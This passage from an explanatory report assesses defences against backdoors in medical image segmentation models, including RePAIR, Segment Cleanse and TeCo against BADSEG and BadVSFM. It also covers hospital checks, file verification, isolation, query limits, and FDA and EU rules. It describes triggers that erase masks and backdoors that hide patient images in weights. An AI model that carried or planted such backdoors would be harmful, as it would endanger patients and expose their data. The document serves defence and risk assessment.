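After the defence, DeepLabV3+'s mean IoU on clean images rose from an average of 73.3% to 74.5%, while SegFormer's fell from 75.8% to 72.3%.

The other defences were less consistent. Fine-tuning cut the ASR of some attacks on DeepLabV3+ to between 6% and 13%, but it also lowered the network's mean IoU on clean images to 38%. It hardly helped on SegFormer. ABL left SegFormer with a mean IoU of 22.5%, too low to be useful.

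Segment Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the decoder, did better than older defences are generally thought to do. On DeepLabV3+, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of four of the eight attacks to 3.3% or less without harming clean performance. It failed against most of the others, and on SegFormer it left the ASR between 21% and 94%.

RePAIR was less effective on PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which a photograph typically shows one kind of object against a varied background. The attacks relabelled people as background. RePAIR cut BADSEG's ASR from 92% to 20% on DeepLabV3+ and from 96% to 0.3% on SegFormer. This test is probably the closest to a medical one, since a tumour mask also separates one object from a large and varied background. Brosch and Maag don't give the networks' clean performance on this dataset before the repair, so any loss caused by the repair is unclear.

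They also tried five attacks on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, but none had an attack success rate above 5%. They didn't run the defence because there was no working backdoor to repair.

### What RePAIR needs, and why SAM doesn't provide it

RePAIR probably needs a fair number of triggered images to work, because without them the attacked classes wouldn't produce more contradictions than others. Brosch and Maag don't state how many triggered images their pool contained, but their settings for SegFormer require a group of at least 12 suspicious images. If a trigger appeared in 1 scan in 1,000, a hospital would need about 12,000 scans to collect that many, and an attack on one patient would be over long before then.

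RePAIR, as designed, doesn't cover prompt-driven models such as SAM. A street-scene network is meant to label every car as a car, so the features it computes for cars have a meaningful average. SAM only separates the prompted object from everything else. A liver pixel is part of the object if the user clicks on the liver but part of the background if the user clicks on the kidney, so neither category has stable features. RePAIR might be adapted to a model that always segments the same organ, but Brosch and Maag did not test it on SAM or medical images.

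BadVSFM would be particularly hard for RePAIR to counter. RePAIR depends on traces of the real object surviving inside the network, and after BadVSFM's encoder training, those traces might survive only in the earlier layers, if at all.

### Do defences still fail?

For networks with fixed classes, BADSEG's March 2026 conclusion that effective mitigation of segmentation backdoors "remains largely unresolved" now looks too pessimistic. RePAIR worked against all four of BADSEG's class-level attacks, and BADSEG tested six defences but not Segment Cleanse or any other form of trigger reconstruction.

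However, RePAIR's tests left out BADSEG's more selective attacks, such as the one on red cars, which would give RePAIR fewer contradictions to find. They also left out attackers who knew about RePAIR and also trained the network to disguise its internal features. The results come from a single team, but the code is public, so others can check them.

The earlier conclusion mostly holds for SAM and its medical versions. The only detailed tests of defences are those on BadVSFM, and no defence tested substantially weakened the backdoor.

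### Checks a hospital could run

A hospital can protect a patient by noticing that a particular mask may be wrong and having somebody look at it, without having to prove that the model has a backdoor.

| Check | What it might catch | What it could miss | Evidence from the studies above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any empty mask that follows a prompt | An erased organ or tumour | A mask with the wrong shape or size | Not tested as a defence |
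| Compare with a model from an independent source | A large error by one model | A small shift in the outline, or a backdoor that both models share | Not tested |
| Repeat with a blurred or noisy image | A trigger that stops working when altered | A robust trigger | TeCo found 12% to 38% of BADSEG's triggered images |
| Repeat after cropping the margins | A patch outside the body | A trigger on the organ or spread over the whole image | BadVSFM tests covered only part of the patch |
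| Repeat with a different prompt | A backdoor that works with only some prompts | A backdoor trained on every type of prompt | ASR measured by prompt type, but not as a check |
| Add common triggers to copies of scans | A backdoor with a similar trigger | An unusual trigger | Not tested |

Flagging empty masks is the simplest check and would catch BadVSFM's main attack. A prompt indicates that there is something to outline, so an empty mask is worth reviewing whatever the cause. Software can apply this rule even when another program supplies the box prompts.

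Comparing two models is probably the most useful general check, but they have to be independent. MedSAM and RobustMedSAM share an image encoder, so both could inherit the same backdoor. Models with different designs could also share a backdoor if their makers trained them on the same poisoned dataset.

Models without backdoors also disagree with each other. Suppose two models differ noticeably on 5% of scans, and 1 in 1,000 scans contains a trigger. In 10,000 scans, staff would review about 500 ordinary disagreements and at most 10 caused by the backdoor. That workload may be acceptable in radiotherapy, where staff already review every outline. But a threshold loose enough to avoid constant alarms would miss an outline that is 1 mm too small.

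Repeating the segmentation on corrupted images looks less promising. At TeCo's most sensitive setting, a hospital would flag about 160 of every 1,000 clean scans and still miss most of the triggered ones. *ODPure* (2026) proposes a related method for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. The method tries to restore a suspicious image, rather than discard it, by using the agreement between several corrupted copies. A segmentation version would have to combine whole masks and might blur the edges that matter most to a doctor.

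Cropping is more direct. If the trigger is a patch in the corner of a scan, cutting off the corner removes it. If the model produces an empty mask for the full scan but a normal one for the cropped scan, that would be strong evidence that something in the margin caused the failure, though not necessarily an attack.

Moving the box or clicking somewhere else is unlikely to help against BadVSFM, because its attacker prepares for every type of prompt. Mask prompts halved the attack's success rate, but they require a correct outline of one slice, so the hospital would have to do part of the model's work by hand.

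Before using a model on patients, the hospital can test it on copies of ordinary scans with patches, text or black edges added, which takes little work. The added mark doesn't have to match the attacker's exactly. BadVSFM's patch still emptied about 92% of masks with point prompts after a colour shift, and its position hardly mattered. The hospital should also run the marked scans through a model from another source, since a model without a backdoor may also make mistakes when a patch covers part of the image.

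## What can hospitals do, and what do regulators require?

A hospital can block many of these attacks by checking where a model comes from and controlling what leaves its computers, but these precautions cannot show that the model's weights are free of backdoors. US law requires manufacturers of internet-capable medical devices to manage cybersecurity risks, but official guidance on poisoned models is mostly nonbinding. A hospital that downloads a research model and adapts it takes on much of the work that a manufacturer would otherwise do.

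### Choosing a source

A hospital is safest getting a model from the team that trained it. Downloading MedSAM from its developers' own page avoids doctored copies that others have uploaded, as in the BadVSFM study. The model could still have been trained on poisoned scans from public datasets, because the developers wouldn't know the scans were poisoned.

Before adopting a model, a hospital can ask which base model it was built on, which datasets it was trained on and who has changed its weights since. If somebody later finds that a dataset was poisoned, the hospital can use the answers to tell whether its model is affected, though the answers won't reveal a backdoor by themselves. A large number of downloads is weak evidence of safety, since most users test models only on clean images.

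### Checking hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number that changes completely if even one of the model's weights changes. If the hash of the downloaded file matches the one the publisher announced, the hospital has the file that the publisher released. This check detects a copy that somebody altered on the way, but it can fail if the hash came from the same website as the file, because an intruder there could replace both.

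A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who controls the website but not the private key can't sign an altered file.

A signature proves who published a model, but not that the model has no backdoor. A publisher that unknowingly trained on poisoned scans will sign the backdoored model in good faith, and a malicious publisher can sign one too. A stranger who uploads "MedSAM-improved" can also give it a valid signature with their own key, so the hospital has to know whose key it is checking against.

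Hospitals can also record a hash of the model after fine-tuning and check it whenever the software loads the file. This would detect a swap of the weights on the server, unless the attacker could also edit the recorded hash. It wouldn't detect a Rowhammer attack, which changes the weights in memory without altering the file.

### Loading the file safely

Some file formats, such as safetensors, hold only arrays of numbers with their names and shapes. They contain no instructions, so they block attacks in which opening the file runs the attacker's code, as with the MONAI flaws. They don't block a backdoor in the weights, which loads normally. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the hospital can convert it once on an isolated machine and then use the converted copy.

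Running the weights also requires code that defines the network, and some publishers supply their own. The attack that made language models memorise passwords was hidden in such code, so a safe weights file does little to protect a hospital that also runs unreviewed code. The hospital can avoid running the publisher's code by loading the weights into a network definition from a well-maintained library. This should also remove an architectural backdoor, because the added operations are in the publisher's definition, not the library's.

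### Isolating training

The hospital can fine-tune on a machine with no internet connection, using an account that can read only the images for that project. Malicious code then can't send scans out or search the rest of the archive. But a data trap or a memory backdoor writes the images into the weights, which the hospital copies off the isolated machine when training ends. Isolation also doesn't protect against a backdoor that was in the model from the start.

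Removing names and burned-in text from the training images limits the harm if the images leak, but software can still reconstruct a recognisable face from a detailed head scan.

Training masks also need protection. If the system records who drew or changed each mask, and a second person approves changes, it will be harder for an insider to add false examples undetected. The reviewer could still miss a small, plausible error in a mask.

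### Restricting queries and export

A hospital can limit who may query the model and how often, and can return only the finished mask instead of a probability for each pixel. These measures hinder both the pixel-by-pixel search for a training image and membership inference.

Query limits protect against some attacks better than others. The pixel-by-pixel search may need about 10,000 queries for one small image, which would take 50 days at a limit of 200 a day. Under the same limit, an attacker using a memory backdoor could retrieve one slice per query, or 3,000 slices in 15 days.

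None of this matters to an attacker who receives the weights. A sensible rule is to treat a fine-tuned model as a copy of its training images, so that whoever approves the release of patient images also approves the release of the model. The rule should also cover federated learning updates and models sent back to a supplier for support. Technical countermeasures, such as further fine-tuning before export, stop some methods of hiding data in the weights but only weaken others.

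### Reviewing masks and keeping a version to return to

Clinical review catches missing organs and other obvious errors, but the physicians in the bladder cancer study left most of each subtler error uncorrected. Review is more useful if the hospital records the model's hash, the prompt, the original mask and the corrected mask every time the model is used. If somebody later discovers a trigger, staff can identify the patients whose masks came from the affected model.

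The hospital should also keep an earlier version of the model offline, together with its hash. Restoring that version removes the backdoor if someone tampered with a later update or with the file on the server, but it doesn't recover images that have already leaked. If the backdoor was in the downloaded base model, every version contains it, so the hospital needs a fallback model from a different source, or staff have to draw outlines by hand temporarily.

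### What US law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but the first condition is that the software must not analyse medical images, according to Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026). A segmentation tool sold for patient care can't qualify for the exemption because it analyses these images.

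The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison includes performance testing, which a backdoored model could pass.

Three sets of binding rules are relevant:

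- **Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act** covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. According to FDA, it binds whoever submits the device for marketing. As the Congressional Research Service explains, that company needs processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale.
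- **The quality-system rule** applies to device manufacturers generally. Its revised version took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopts the international standard ISO 13485, which makes risk management part of the whole quality system.
- **The reporting rules** require manufacturers to tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Hospitals also have to report deaths linked to a device to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries at least to the manufacturer.

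None of these rules requires a manufacturer to test for backdoors. Section 524B also requires a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, including open-source ones, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It is unclear whether downloaded weights count as a software component, so a hospital that wants to know whether a product contains SAM or MedSAM should ask separately.

FDA recognised a similar problem with generative AI-enabled medical devices in an August 2026 discussion paper, summarised in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Many of these devices rely on other companies' foundation models, whose training data and design are hard to inspect, so it is difficult to trace an error to its source. The FDA paper doesn't cover segmentation models or commit the agency to anything, but a product built on SAM could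 have the same weakness.

### What FDA only recommends

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final guidance, issued on 3 February 2026 to replace a June 2025 version. Even final guidance isn't binding, and a company can meet the legal requirements in another way. The new version changed little. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), it falls in the category of guidance that FDA uses for minor changes and clarifications, in this case to match the new quality-system rule.

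FDA's guidance covers devices in general and doesn't prescribe specific technical measures, according to lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government (*FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026). The most useful part for hospitals is probably its advice that manufacturers should give users enough information to judge a product's security before they buy it. FDA also says hospitals share responsibility for cybersecurity, but that statement doesn't create a legal duty for them.

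The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) is much more specific about AI. It lists seven threats: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. It mentions backdoors under model bias, as a way to trigger biased behaviour later.

The draft was still not final in early October 2026. FDA had placed it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. The final version will be advice, like the cybersecurity guidance.

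Some of the draft's recommendations would do little against a backdoor. FDA asks for at least two security tests of the model. Fuzz testing feeds malformed inputs to the software, but a scan with a trigger can be a valid image. In penetration testing, specialists try to break in, which might show that an outsider can replace the weights but not that the weights already contain a backdoor. FDA also suggests using hashes to protect training data. Hashes reveal later changes to the data, but not a mask that was already false when the manufacturer calculated the hash.

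The advice on validation may be more useful, although FDA didn't write it with backdoors in mind. The draft recommends reporting results separately for different hospitals and types of imaging equipment. If a backdoor responded to the mark of one scanner, those results could show that the model fails on that scanner's images. However, the draft recommends including enough patients for a statistically reliable comparison only in groups about which the manufacturer makes a specific claim.

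FDA also encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after sale, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for 510(k) products, which include most AI devices. It says users are less likely to notice a change when a device is part of a highly automated process. Congress has told FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

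### AAMI CR515:2025

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, covers the same threats in its consensus report *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515:2025). The report addresses threats to devices that use machine learning, from data collection through to maintenance.

*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives more detail. CR515 describes 15 types of threat, including poisoned data or weights that introduce a backdoor, attacks that extract training data, and compromised third-party components. It adds advice on machine learning to AAMI's existing standard for managing security risks.

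The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards on 19 February 2026. Manufacturers can refer to it when they apply to sell a device, but they don't have to follow it. Arnett, writing in 24x7, suggests that hospitals can ask about it when they buy equipment. A hospital could also ask how the manufacturer assessed the risk of poisoning in any pretrained weights it used.

Advice can still affect what companies do. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that FDA is asking dramatically more cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of these questions were about products that don't connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm sells advice on applications to FDA and gives no figures, so its report is an informed impression.

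### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with poisoned models more directly than US law does. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning). It also covers altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for judgement, and the Act doesn't name a test that would prove a model hasn't been poisoned.

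AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess the product, as it does for most software used in diagnosis or treatment.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of these duties, so the 2028 date may matter less for those devices.

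The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the minimum security measures that the user's computer system needs. The regulation doesn't mention poisoning, but a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that its risk management can leave out a well-documented attack.

### A cleared product and a downloaded model

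The manufacturer of a cleared product has tested a particular version, must handle complaints and can issue a correction. In the US, a significant change to the product usually needs a new submission to FDA, unless FDA accepted the change in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out what the manufacturer will modify and how it will check the result. It does not cover a hospital retraining the product on its own initiative.

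SAM is a research model, and its Apache 2.0 licence provides the software without any warranty and largely excludes liability for damage. No regulator has reviewed the weights for use in patient care. A hospital that fine-tunes them on its own scans and uses the masks in treatment has in effect become the developer, often without a quality system or a security team for that work.

US law is unclear about hospitals that build tools for their own patients. Section 524B applies to someone who submits a device for marketing, which these hospitals may never do. Federal rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registration when they make or alter devices solely for their own practice, but it is uncertain how far this exemption covers a model used across a whole hospital. A hospital that sold the model or supplied it to others would much more clearly be acting as a manufacturer.

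The EU has explicit rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. Under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, the hospital must have a suitable quality system, document the design, review clinical experience and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It can't transfer the device to another organisation, so sharing the adapted model with a partner hospital could break the conditions of the exemption. Sharing the model could also expose patient images.

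### Who is responsible?

The table shows who would usually have to act. It is simplified because contracts and national laws differ, and courts have rarely had to rule on backdoored medical models.

| Situation | False mask | Leak of patient images |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared product, used as sold | The manufacturer for the product; the hospital and clinician for how they use and check it | The hospital; also the supplier, if it handled the images |
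| Cleared product that the hospital retrains | The hospital for its changes; the manufacturer for faults that were there before | The hospital, and any company that did the training for it |
| Research model that the hospital adapts | Mainly the hospital | The hospital |
| Model trained jointly by several hospitals | Each hospital for its own use, and the supplier if there is one | Each hospital for its own patients; the server's operator under its contract and privacy law |

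The person who planted the backdoor is also liable, and probably guilty of a crime, but the hospital may never find out who it was. The publisher of a research model could be liable if it knew about the tampering, but a claim against it would be difficult if it had unknowingly used a poisoned dataset.

A hospital remains responsible to its patients for leaked images even if a supplier caused the leak. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to inform affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. A company that handles patient data for the hospital must notify the hospital of a breach. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a hospital normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, and must tell patients if the risk to them is high. A contract can make the supplier pay for a breach, but it doesn't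 remove the hospital's duties.

Releasing a fine-tuned model can itself be a data breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A model with a data trap or a memory backdoor would fail this test, even if the hospital did not know the model contained the images.
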